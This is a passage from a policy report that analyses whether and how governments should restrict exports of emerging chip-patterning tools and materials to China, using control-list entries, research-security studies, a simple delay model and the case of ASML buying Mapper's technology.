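A control could have stopped the joint work only by overriding the exclusion. Johns Hopkins would then have needed a licence to discuss unpublished results with its Chinese partners, and probably to employ Chinese students on the project. The university would have lost colleagues, and the work's part-funders, the US Department of Energy and the National Science Foundation (NSF), would have got less research for their money. The control could also have hurt the group's research on using these films as membranes to separate gases.

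China would have lost less, because the basic chemistry was already public. In *Zinc Imidazolate Films as an All-Dry Resist Technology*, Lee, Abdel-Rahman and colleagues had used an electron beam to draw 22-nanometre lines in zinc-based films. All the institutions behind that paper were American. In a June 2025 preprint, *Extreme Ultraviolet and Beyond Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography using Amorphous Zeolitic Imidazolate Resists*, Waltz, Zhou and colleagues tested the films with EUV and 6.7-nanometre light. Intel was among the partners, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *Viability of aZnMIm As A Resist For EUV Lithography* (2025). No Chinese institution took part, but Chinese chemists could read both papers.

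The security argument is stronger for EUV than for 6.7-nanometre light. Waltz and colleagues found that the films also work as EUV resists, so the skills the Chinese partners gained might eventually help the engineers building an EUV machine in Shenzhen. But a better resist would not fix that project's main weakness, which is its mirrors.

### Resists, templates and self-assembling polymers

Governments can restrict patterning materials as well as machines, and the American list already covers several.

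| Material | US entry | What brings it under the entry | Licence for China? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imprint resist | 3C002.e | Designed or optimised for imprint machines that print features of 45 nm or less | Yes |
| Resist for EUV and shorter wavelengths | 3C002.a.2 | Optimised for wavelengths between 1 and 15 nm | Yes |
| Electron-beam resist | 3C002.b | Needs a dose of no more than 0.01 microcoulombs per square millimetre | Yes |
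| Imprint template | 3B001.i | Designed for chips in 3A001 | Yes |
| Positive resist for older DUV scanners | 3C992 | Optimised for wavelengths between 193 and 370 nm | Generally no |
| Block copolymers for self-assembly | None | – | Generally no |

Most of these entries depend on what the maker designed the material to do rather than what it contains. Imprint resist hardens under ultraviolet light, as many industrial coatings and adhesives do. A customs officer could not tell them apart by sight, and even chemical analysis might not reveal the intended use. Likewise, a single Johns Hopkins film could serve as a resist or a gas membrane, and its ingredients are ordinary chemicals such as 2-methylimidazole, which also helps harden epoxy resin.

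The electron-beam entry uses a measurable test, but a poor one for advanced chips. It covers fast resists, which need few electrons. At the maximum dose, only about six would land on a square 10 nanometres wide. The number would vary enough from one square to the next that a resist this sensitive would print very fine features unreliably. The entry misses the slower resists that laboratories use for their finest work, such as the common resist PMMA, a form of acrylic plastic that needs roughly a hundred times the dose.

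Templates are easier to recognise because they carry a pattern. A template with simple test lines seems to fall outside 3B001.i, since it is not designed for a listed chip, so a laboratory could probably send one to a Chinese partner. The partner could still learn something from it about how templates wear.

Block copolymers, the two-part molecules used in self-assembly, would be the hardest to control. They are also used in shoe soles, road surfaces and medicines, so a control on the whole class would be far too broad. Officials could restrict only polymers with very uniform chains and almost no metal contamination, since chipmaking needs both. But Chinese chemists already make such polymers in the laboratory, so a control would at most slow China's supply of factory-grade material.

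### What scientists said in 2018

Scientists raised many of these problems when the Commerce Department began work under Section 1758, the procedure for controlling emerging technologies. In November 2018 the department asked for comments on 14 broad fields, including microprocessors, quantum technology and advanced materials. Axios' *Trump administration's proposed export controls could hinder tech research* (2018) reported that researchers feared the rules would hamper American work in strategically important areas.

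SPIE, an international society for optics and photonics, urged its members to give feedback on controls on emerging technology. Its government affairs director, Jennifer Douris O'Bryan, warned that a badly run process could hamper growth in "many significant research fields", the trade site optics.org reported in *SPIE urges industry feedback on emerging technology controls* (2018). She also pointed out that new American controls could spread through the Wassenaar group to laboratories in many other countries.

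The researcher Sam Weiss Evans submitted a more detailed objection, *Advice to the US Dept of Commerce* (2019). Evans wrote that it can take up to four years to identify a technology and get other countries to control it, and therefore recommended listing only technologies that the United States was certain to have, and other countries certain to lack, throughout that time. Officials would probably have to describe an immature technology by its method, because nobody yet knows which performance figures matter. For that reason, Evans also wanted every such entry to expire automatically.

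Few new patterning methods would pass Evans's test. Nanoimprint fails because Canon is Japanese and China has Prinano. A Norwegian start-up is developing atom beams, and several countries study self-assembly. Hydrogen depassivation comes closest because Zyvex in Texas leads the field, but the technique is still far too slow for production. Evans's test may be too strict, though, because the United States does not need to be the only source if the other suppliers are all allies who agree to the same control.

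Officials have added narrow entries to the control list, such as the one for EUV mask software. They have not imposed the restrictions on whole fields that people feared most in 2018.

### How much research do security measures discourage?

Rules can discourage even research they allow, especially when scientists find the rules hard to understand and fear the penalties. The best evidence comes from the China Initiative, a Justice Department programme that ran from 2018 to 2022. It was meant to stop economic espionage, but prosecutors also charged academics with hiding their links to China.

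*Caught in the crossfire* (Xie, Lin and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 1,304 scientists of Chinese descent at American universities. Of these, 72 percent did not feel safe as academic researchers, 42 percent were afraid to conduct research and 61 percent had thought about leaving the country. People who felt threatened may have been more likely to answer, and many who think about leaving never do.

Studies of people's actual behaviour show smaller effects. *Building a Wall Around Science* (Flynn, Glennon and colleagues, 2024) finds that between 2016 and 2019 ethnically Chinese graduate students became 16 percent less likely to enter an American doctoral programme, and those who did enter became 4 percent less likely to stay in the United States after graduating. Tensions between the United States and China also reduced the productivity of ethnically Chinese scientists in the United States by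 2 to 6 percent.

In *The impact of US–China tensions on US science*, Jia, Roberts and colleagues (2024) studied more than 113,000 life scientists. They report that after the National Institutes of Health began investigating foreign ties in 2018, scientists with Chinese collaborators became less productive than those with collaborators elsewhere. *Nature* reported in 2022 that the number of authors with both American and Chinese affiliations had fallen by more than 20 percent in three years. The pandemic must account for some of that fall.

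Some Chinese research suffered too. *Does Chinese Research Hinge on US Coauthors?* (Aghion and colleagues, 2023) finds that after 2018 Chinese researchers who had worked with Americans published papers of lower average quality. Flynn and colleagues find no drop in the average productivity of researchers in China. These findings can both be true because most Chinese researchers had no American partner to lose. The first finding gives a government that wants to slow China down a reason to restrict collaboration.

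None of these studies is about patterning, and most of the fear came from criminal cases and investigations. A new entry on the control list would probably frighten scientists less, especially if the exclusion for published research stays in place. If ethnically Chinese scientists in the United States wrote 100 papers a year on new patterning methods, a 2 to 6 percent fall would mean two to six fewer. Losing students could matter more in such a small field, because a group with one imprint machine may depend on two or three people who know how to run it.

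### The case for a narrower exclusion

Some security officials and members of Congress think the exclusion lets too much through. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, cites an estimate that nearly $1 billion of federal money went to research involving Chinese defence-linked organisations between 2019 and 2025 (FDD (2026)). *New Pentagon Research Security Initiatives Announced Following Select Committee Investigations*, from the House Select Committee on China, counts about 1,400 papers with Chinese partners in two years, more than 700 of them with partners from China's defence research and industrial base. These figures do not show what the Chinese partners learned or how much of the work related to making chips.

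People also take home skills that never appear in a paper. Prinano's founder, who trained under a nanoimprint pioneer in the United States, is probably the best example in patterning. A new control on imprint machines would not have prevented that training, because university courses and research meant for publication were exempt. To prevent it, the government would have had to keep Chinese students out of the field, including those who would have stayed to work for American companies.

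In September 2024 two House committees proposed banning all research with the riskiest Chinese organisations, such as military laboratories, according to Export Compliance Daily's *House Panels Call for More Guardrails on Research With China* (2024). They also proposed blocking a wider range of partnerships on dual-use, critical or emerging technology, which would very likely include new patterning methods.

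So far, the government has mainly restricted who researchers can work with. Pentagon grants for fundamental research now prohibit collaboration with any organisation on a US restricted list, according to the House Select Committee on China's *Chairman Moolenaar Supports Department of War's Adoption of Sweeping Research Security Prohibition* (2026). The NSF has since adopted a similar policy, the committee reports. These funding conditions don't formally change the export exclusion, but laboratories that depend on federal grants have to obey them. Under such a rule, the Johns Hopkins group would have to stop working with a Chinese university only if that university were on a list, whereas a ban covering all emerging technology could have ended the collaboration regardless of the partners.

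## When does early control do better than waiting, and what lies between a ban and open trade?

An early ban on a patterning tool delays China only if losing foreign help slows it down more than the extra domestic effort speeds it up. The delay also has to outweigh the ban's drawbacks, and most immature tools will probably never make advanced chips. Governments can often do better by waiting until a tool has been shown to work, if they can agree on a control before China has installed many machines. They can also choose from several measures that are less strict than a ban and have fewer drawbacks.

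### A small model of the delay

Suppose each year China has some chance of mastering a new patterning technology, meaning that its factories start using it to make advanced chips. While China can import the machines, it has a chance h0 of succeeding by its own efforts, which include hiring foreign engineers and buying companies. Imported machines, and the help that comes with them, add a further chance, m. A ban removes m but makes China try harder, which raises its chance of succeeding by its own efforts from h0 to h1.

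If something has the same chance of happening each year, the average wait for it is one divided by that chance, so a one-in-five chance means an average wait of five years. China therefore waits an average of 1/(h0 + m) years without a ban and 1/h1 years with one. The ban delays China only if the yearly chance it adds, h1 − h0, is smaller than the chance it removes, m. The numbers below are illustrative, not estimates.

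| | Ban provokes a modest effort | Ban provokes a huge effort |
|---|---|---|
| h0 (alone, imports allowed) | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| m (added by imports) | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| h1 (alone, under a ban) | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| Average wait without a ban | 5 years | 5 years |
| Average wait with a ban | 10 years | 4 years |
| Effect of the ban | 5 years' delay | China succeeds 1 year sooner |

If China did not respond to the ban, it would need 20 years instead of 5, so D, the delay without a response, is 15 years in both columns. S, the time China's response saves, is 10 years in one column and 16 in the other.

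With these numbers, a ban backfires only if it more than quadruples China's own chance of success. Research spending at the Chinese firms affected by the 2007 American rule rose by about half. If the chance of success rose in the same proportion, h1 would be 0.075 and China would wait about 13 years. But the ban causes such a long delay only because imports are assumed to contribute three times as much as China's own work. If m were 0.03, the same response would mean the ban delayed China by only ten months, from 12.5 years to 13.3. This lower value of m may be closer to the truth for nanoimprint, since existing licence requirements already limit what China could learn from Canon.

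The calculation also assumes that every supplier joins the ban. Suppose one country stops selling but others continue, so that m falls only to 0.10, while China still doubles its own efforts. The total chance is then 0.20 a year, the same as before, so the ban achieves nothing. CSIS's *The Double-Edged Sword of Semiconductor Export Controls* attributes this kind of substitution, the "design-out" of American tools, to unilateral American controls.

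*A Model of the Chip War* (Park 2021) describes how new suppliers can appear even when the existing ones cooperate with a sanction. In the model, the leading supplier at first keeps weaker rivals out by lowering its price whenever a customer threatens to leave. Once the supplier's government forbids the sale, the customer helps a weaker rival improve its product and adapts its own factory to use that product. After both have paid for these changes, the customer has little reason to return, even if the government lifts the sanction. Park concludes that such a sanction fails unless nearly all existing and potential suppliers cooperate. For nanoimprint, the potential supplier is Prinano, and no allied government can make it cooperate.

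The delay then has to be multiplied by p, the chance that the technology ever matters. At 10 percent, five years of delay is worth the same as half a year for certain. If Canon lost five sales a year at $15 million each for the ten years that China took to succeed, the ban would cost it $750 million in revenue, or $1.5 billion for each expected year of delay. If p were 50 percent, the cost per expected year would fall to $300 million. The $1.5 billion figure overstates the loss, because Chinese customers would soon stop buying a machine that did not work. Neither figure includes the harm to alliances and research, which is harder to put in dollars.

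### Where the model is too simple

In the model, a ban is a way to gain time, which fits the historical record. Gallagher and colleagues reviewed post-Cold War attempts to keep countries from acquiring technology for weapons of mass destruction. Denial slowed determined countries but rarely stopped them, and it spurred them to develop the technology themselves.

Outcomes vary widely around the average wait. With the numbers in the left-hand column, China has a 67 percent chance of success within five years if it can import and 41 percent if it cannot. Those percentages are more useful than the averages to someone who cares mainly about the next five years. According to an issue brief from the International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE), the debate over chip controls depends on how soon transformative AI arrives and what China's chip industry can make by then. If the decisive years came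 around 2030, delaying a Chinese tool from 2035 to 2040 would be worth very little.

The chance that a technology works is also linked to how easily China can master it. If nanoimprint's defects have a simple fix, p is high, but so are h0 and h1. Only the delay China would face if the technology worked matters, and it is probably shorter than an average over all cases.

A constant yearly chance also ignores how knowledge builds up. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a study of agreements to restrain AI, models a follower closing a gap with a leader. The follower does its own research at speed a, and diffusion (what it picks up from the leader) closes a share δ of the remaining gap in each period. If the initial gap is G, the simplest version gives a catch-up time of

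T = ln(1 + δG/a) / δ.

Suppose the follower is ten years of work behind, and each year its own research closes half a year of the gap while diffusion closes a fifth of whatever remains. It catches up in about 8 years. A control that halved diffusion would lengthen this to 11 years, but the added delay would disappear if the follower increased its research speed by about 60 percent.

In this version, diffusion helps most when the follower is furthest behind, which is an argument for controlling early. The argument is weaker for nanoimprint, because Canon has not yet worked out how to make processors with it and so cannot pass that knowledge to China.

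Another simplification is treating success with imported machines as equivalent to success with domestic ones. A factory that depends on Canon can lose its supply of templates, unlike one supplied by Prinano. An exporting country might therefore prefer China to succeed in five years with imported machines rather than in six with its own.

A ban may also reduce p if Canon needs Chinese customers to perfect the machine. That would shut China out, but the allies would lose a cheaper alternative to EUV.

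### When is it safe to wait?

Governments could wait to see whether a tool works in allied factories and ban it only if it does. In the left-hand column above, China has a 20 percent chance of mastering a working tool in each year that imports continue, so each year of waiting takes a fifth off the delay that a later ban can achieve.

| Ban begins | Delay if the tool works | Delay times the 10% chance that it works | Chance that governments have to pay for a ban |
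|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 5.0 years | 0.50 years | 100% |
| After 1 year | 4.0 years | 0.40 years | 10% |
| After 2 years | 3.2 years | 0.32 years | 10% |
| After 4 years | 2.0 years | 0.20 years | 10% |

If a year of trials showed whether the tool worked, waiting would keep four-fifths of the ban's benefit at a tenth of its expected cost. The saving would be smaller for a more promising tool. If the chance of success were 50 percent, governments would still have to impose the ban and bear that cost half the time.

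A later ban may also cost more, because the toolmaker has more customers by then. If the technology has a 10 percent chance of success, waiting saves money as long as the later ban costs less than ten times as much as the early one. ASML's sales of immersion scanners to China in 2024 were worth more than 60 times the $75 million a year that five nanoimprint machines might bring in. If governments wait until Chinese sales approach that size, waiting no longer saves money.

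Waiting is therefore safe if governments can agree on a control in less time than the tool takes to go from first pilot orders to volume use, and if few machines reach China in the meantime. How long agreement takes depends heavily on the route. Japan took about nine and a half months to follow the American rule of October 2022. According to Evans, the Wassenaar Arrangement needs at least a year to change its common list, after which the United States takes another eight and a half months on average to adopt the change, and some other members take years.

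Wassenaar may not agree at all. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Emerging Technology Division* page lists 46 items that the United States has controlled under Section 1758 through multilateral regimes and one that it controlled alone. That one was software for training neural networks to analyse satellite and other geospatial images. Washington restricted it in January 2020, failed to win consensus at Wassenaar and let the control expire in January 2023. The most recent Wassenaar items on the page date from August 2022. A smaller group of supplier countries could act faster, but only if Washington wants to act, and ChinaTalk notes that the United States has not substantively updated its chip controls since December 2024.

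Patterning tools have usually taken longer than this to mature. ASML shipped a preproduction EUV machine to a chipmaker in 2010 but, by its own account, received the first batch orders for a production-ready model in 2016, three years before EUV-made chips reached consumers. Kioxia is targeting 2027 for nanoimprint, four years after Canon launched its production tool and more than a decade after Toshiba first announced such plans. In both cases, governments would have had time to agree on controls, even through Wassenaar. But a tool could mature faster in China, where chipmakers without EUV would have more reason to push it into production.

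The number of machines delivered matters too, and even a few could add meaningful capacity. If Chinese customers bought five nanoimprint machines a year, they would receive about four during nine and a half months of negotiations between governments. ASML sold about 90 immersion scanners to China in 2024. Running nonstop, a nanoimprint machine with four imprint units and a total throughput of 100 wafers an hour could imprint one layer on about 876,000 wafers a year. If each wafer needed ten imprinted layers, four such machines could supply about 350,000 wafers a year.

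Real output would be far lower, because machines stop for maintenance and many chips would be faulty. Four machines would still matter if the process worked. Waiting would be much safer if governments could cut off the supply of templates afterwards.

Officials also have to notice that a tool has matured. Kioxia publicly discusses its plans and Canon reports on its customers' progress, but Prinano has not named the buyer of its first chipmaking machine, so a breakthrough in China could remain hidden for some time.

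### Measures short of a ban

A partial control can preserve much of a ban's effect. Suppose a measure cuts m from 0.15 to 0.05 and, because Chinese buyers can still get some machines, raises China's chance of succeeding alone only from 0.05 to 0.07. The average wait is then 8.3 years, and the measure achieves two-thirds of the extra delay that a ban would. The table shows what each measure is meant to do and what could undermine it, with h1 as China's chance of succeeding alone under whatever restriction applies.

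| Measure | Intended effect | Possible side effect |
|---|---|---|
| Thresholds on overlay and throughput | Lower m from the best machines | m stays high from machines just outside the limits |
| Control triggered by a milestone | Remove m once p is known to be high | China keeps what it learned earlier |
| Case-by-case licences | Lower m from risky buyers | h1 rises if exporters avoid all buyers |
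| Controls on templates and components | Lower m and h1 | h1 recovers as Chinese suppliers improve |
| Limits on servicing | Lower m after a sale | h1 rises as local firms take over repairs |
| Investment screening | Lower h0 and h1 | p falls if the toolmaker runs out of money |
| Purchase by an allied firm | Lower m, h0 and h1 | p falls if the buyer drops the technology |
| Subsidies and purchase commitments | Raise p and lower the cost of a ban | h0 and h1 rise once China sees that the method works |

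### Thresholds, milestones and licences

A threshold on overlay can block machines accurate enough to make processors while leaving others on sale. The 1.5-nanometre threshold on the American list does this in principle, although the older test of feature size already covers most of the same machines. A throughput threshold would be most useful for electron-beam writers. For example, a limit of one wafer an hour would exempt laboratory machines that take days per wafer. European firms could then compete with Xizhi for Chinese laboratories' business, which would leave Chinese toolmakers with fewer captive customers.

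Buyers can avoid a throughput limit by installing several slower machines. Overlay limits can fail because a machine's specification may understate its overlay accuracy. Canon guarantees overlay of 4 nanometres, but its tests averaged a little over 2. A toolmaker could guarantee a figure just outside a limit and sell a machine that a skilled customer can improve.

Governments could agree on the text of a control now and bring it into force when a tool reaches a milestone. They would then finish most of the negotiating before the control was needed. Evans advises officials to start from the capability that worries them and then look for techniques that provide it. Governments could follow that advice by defining the milestone as a certain number of processor wafers patterned per month below a certain defect rate, whether the tool uses a template, electrons or atoms.

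When a control starts depends heavily on which milestone triggers it. According to Wikipedia's *ASML Holding*, the Belgian research centre Imec used a prototype EUV machine to make the first working 22-nanometre memory cells in 2009. A control triggered by that result would have started seven years before chipmakers ordered EUV machines in batches, while one triggered by the batch orders would have started only three years before EUV-made chips went on sale. Toolmakers would also have a reason to report a milestone late, and a Chinese firm could reach it first without telling anyone.

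The MATCH Act includes a regular review but not this kind of trigger. An amendment text published by the House Rules Committee (2026) requires officials to identify key "chokepoint" equipment within 90 days of enactment and then every year for five years. The bill's test is whether China can make a tool, rather than whether the tool can produce advanced chips.

Case-by-case licences let officials approve sales to a maker of lidar chips and refuse them to a maker of advanced memory. This blocks the sales from which China would learn most while keeping Canon in the market for optical parts. Licensing works only if exporters are willing to apply. The 2007 American rule acted almost like a ban partly because exporters, especially smaller ones, could not tell which Chinese customers had military ties. Liu and colleagues explain that the government also offered to approve trustworthy buyers in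 advance, but most Chinese firms could not meet the requirements. Such a system provokes almost as much domestic effort in China as a ban. Clear lists of approved uses, with deadlines for decisions, would reduce the problem.

Governments can also weaken China's incentive to build its own tools by letting it buy the chips those tools make. CNAS (2020) recommended restricting chipmaking equipment and the expertise to use it while continuing to sell ordinary chips, partly because the sales gave China less reason to develop its own. But China now distrusts foreign supply much more than in 2020, and its government requires chipmakers to buy domestic equipment, so such sales would probably lower h1 less today.

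### Templates, components and servicing

Most restrictions on machines increase demand for Chinese substitutes, but a control on components can hold those substitutes back because Chinese toolmakers still import vacuum pumps, lenses and other parts. The United States restricted one such input, the software for designing EUV masks, in 2020. For nanoimprint, the equivalent inputs are templates and the machines that write them. The older American list, as copied by Westcon-Comstor, already covered precise mask-writing equipment in a separate paragraph from the imprint machines.

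Small parts are harder to control than room-sized machines. Techzine's *ASML supplied essential component to military institute in China* reports findings by the Dutch programme Nieuwsuur that an ASML component reached a research institute of CETC, the state electronics group. The institute says it houses China's only national laboratory for military chips. The Dutch government replied that not every component needs a licence. The case therefore shows a gap in the rules more than a failure to enforce them. Closing such gaps means listing many ordinary parts and checking far more shipments.

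Component controls also become less effective over time. If China used Xizhi or a similar machine to write its own master templates, stopping Dai Nippon Printing's exports would achieve little.

Limits on servicing can affect machines that a government has already allowed to be exported. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that supports the MATCH Act, says that ending service and tightening the rules on DUV sales could make Huawei's existing machines obsolete within a few years. ChinaTalk is less confident, citing the lasers in ASML's DUV scanners, which wear out and need replacing. Separate companies supply them, Cymer (which ASML owns) and Japan's Gigaphoton, and the bill does not make clear whether they would have to stop deliveries. A Chinese firm, Beijing RSLaser, might supply replacements, and unauthorised parts makers are common in the industry.

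China has no fleet of Canon nanoimprint machines, so a servicing limit would have no effect today, but it could make a future sale easier to reverse. Canon could sell a machine on the condition that its own staff maintain it, and the Japanese government could withdraw permission for the maintenance if the customer began making advanced chips. Canon's specialists would have to do the difficult work, because local engineers could stay and keep the machine running after permission was withdrawn. But the specialists would also teach the customer as they worked.

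### How ASML came to buy Mapper's technology

Governments can also keep a technology out of a rival's hands by deciding who owns the company that developed it. The clearest case in patterning is Mapper Lithography, a Dutch firm founded in 2000 that grew out of Delft University of Technology. Its machine wrote directly on the wafer with more than 13,000 electron beams at once, according to the technology site Habr. Mapper installed the first one at the French research centre CEA-Leti in 2014 and launched the product in February 2015, according to a company announcement that DeZwarteRidder copied to an investors' forum in *De Grote Concurrent*. Mapper never delivered a machine that could make chips in volume.

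According to an article in the Dutch newspaper NRC, reposted on SemiWiki, Mapper depended on outside money. In 2012 it took investment from Rusnano, a Russian state company, and in return built a factory in Moscow to make the tiny lenses that focus the beams. Investment screening could have blocked the deal and kept the factory out of Russia, where it passed on skills that no export control could take back. But without Rusnano's money, Mapper might have failed sooner.

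Mapper still ran out of money and went bankrupt on 28 December 2018, when it had about 270 employees. According to Computable's *Mapper Lithography is failliet wellicht doorstart* (2018), its accountants had warned year after year that it might not survive, and the Dutch government had finally demanded repayment of the loans it had given the company.

One month later, on 28 January 2019, ASML (2019) announced that it would buy Mapper's intellectual property and offer jobs to its research and assembly staff. In the announcement, ASML referred to keeping innovation in the Netherlands and did not mention security.

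NRC reported a different reason for the purchase. According to van Gerven's summary of that reporting, *Pentagon pushed for ASML's acquisition of Mapper*, the American military first tried to rescue Mapper through a contractor. By then, Mapper was marketing its machine as a way to give each chip a unique circuit, which is useful for security. When the rescue failed, the Pentagon realised that the technology was for sale and that Mapper had previously approached Chinese investors. It urged the Dutch government to step in. Mona Keijzer, the state secretary for economic affairs, asked ASML to bid, and ASML outbid the competition.

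ASML had little commercial interest in Mapper's machine, having decided around 2000 that electron beams would never be fast enough for mass production. A week before the purchase, its chief executive, Peter Wennink, told van Gerven's publication that the market was "one tool a year at most". ASML did have a use for Mapper's engineers, more than 100 of whom went to work on inspecting chips with electron beams. ASML's *Marco Wieland* credits Mapper's co-founder with an inspection system that uses thousands of beams.

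The governments therefore seem to have acted for security reasons, while ASML gained skilled staff and patents that it could use elsewhere. The evidence for the security motive is good, but it comes from a single investigation by the newspaper NRC, on which both van Gerven and the SemiWiki post rely. ASML's silence about the motive is only weak evidence against it, because the company would have had little reason to publicize pressure from the Pentagon.

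The purchase kept Mapper's patents and most of its specialists out of Chinese and Russian hands without any new export rule. It also ended Mapper's work on patterning, which some of the other bidders had wanted to continue, according to Habr. In the model, the purchase lowered China's chances but also lowered p for everyone, though probably not by much, since the machine had failed to reach volume production in almost 20 years.

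Buying a company does not stop all of its know-how from leaking, either. In July 2025 a Rotterdam court sentenced a Russian former ASML employee to three years in prison for breaching sanctions by sharing sensitive information with someone in Russia (Euronews, 2025). The engineer had come to ASML from Mapper. Specialists told NRC that the files were fairly generic, and the ASML documents did not include blueprints, so the damage may have been slight. But ASML's monitoring system had recorded suspicious downloads in December 2020 without raising an alarm.

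Park's model suggests that buying a potential rival can work better than a sanction because a merger removes a supplier that the target might otherwise help to improve. But this works only for companies that are for sale in friendly countries, so an allied firm could buy a start-up working on atom beams or X-rays but not Prinano. ASML was also an unusually suitable buyer because it was rich, Dutch and able to employ the staff. If only the existing monopolist can afford such purchases, governments may protect a chokepoint but lose the competition that could have produced a better tool.

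### Paying for allied development

Subsidies and purchase commitments make up for the early customers a toolmaker would lose under a ban, which lowers the ban's cost, but they do not directly reduce what China can import or build. Extra trials in allied factories would also show sooner whether the technology works, so governments would not have to wait as long before deciding on a control.

Successful trials would also encourage China. Prinano's investors would learn from Kioxia's public results that nanoimprint can work in volume, just as Chinese engineers know from ASML's success that EUV can. The allies would still gain on balance if their own factories adopted the machine first, but h0 and h1 would probably both rise. Keeping detailed defect results confidential would limit the effect.

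The way a government pays affects who bears the risk. If it subsidizes a tool that fails, taxpayers lose money. It could instead commit to buying a certain number of machines once they meet agreed targets for defects and overlay, so that it pays only if the tool works. Canon could finance the work until then, but a start-up might not survive that long. Mapper had a product on the market for almost four years before it collapsed, and an order that depended on volume production would not have paid its staff in the meantime.

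Government support also has to last until the technology matures. The Dutch government called in its loans to Mapper and within weeks asked ASML to keep the company's technology out of foreign hands. A government that considers a young toolmaker important to security would do better to coordinate its lenders and export-control officials before the company runs out of money.
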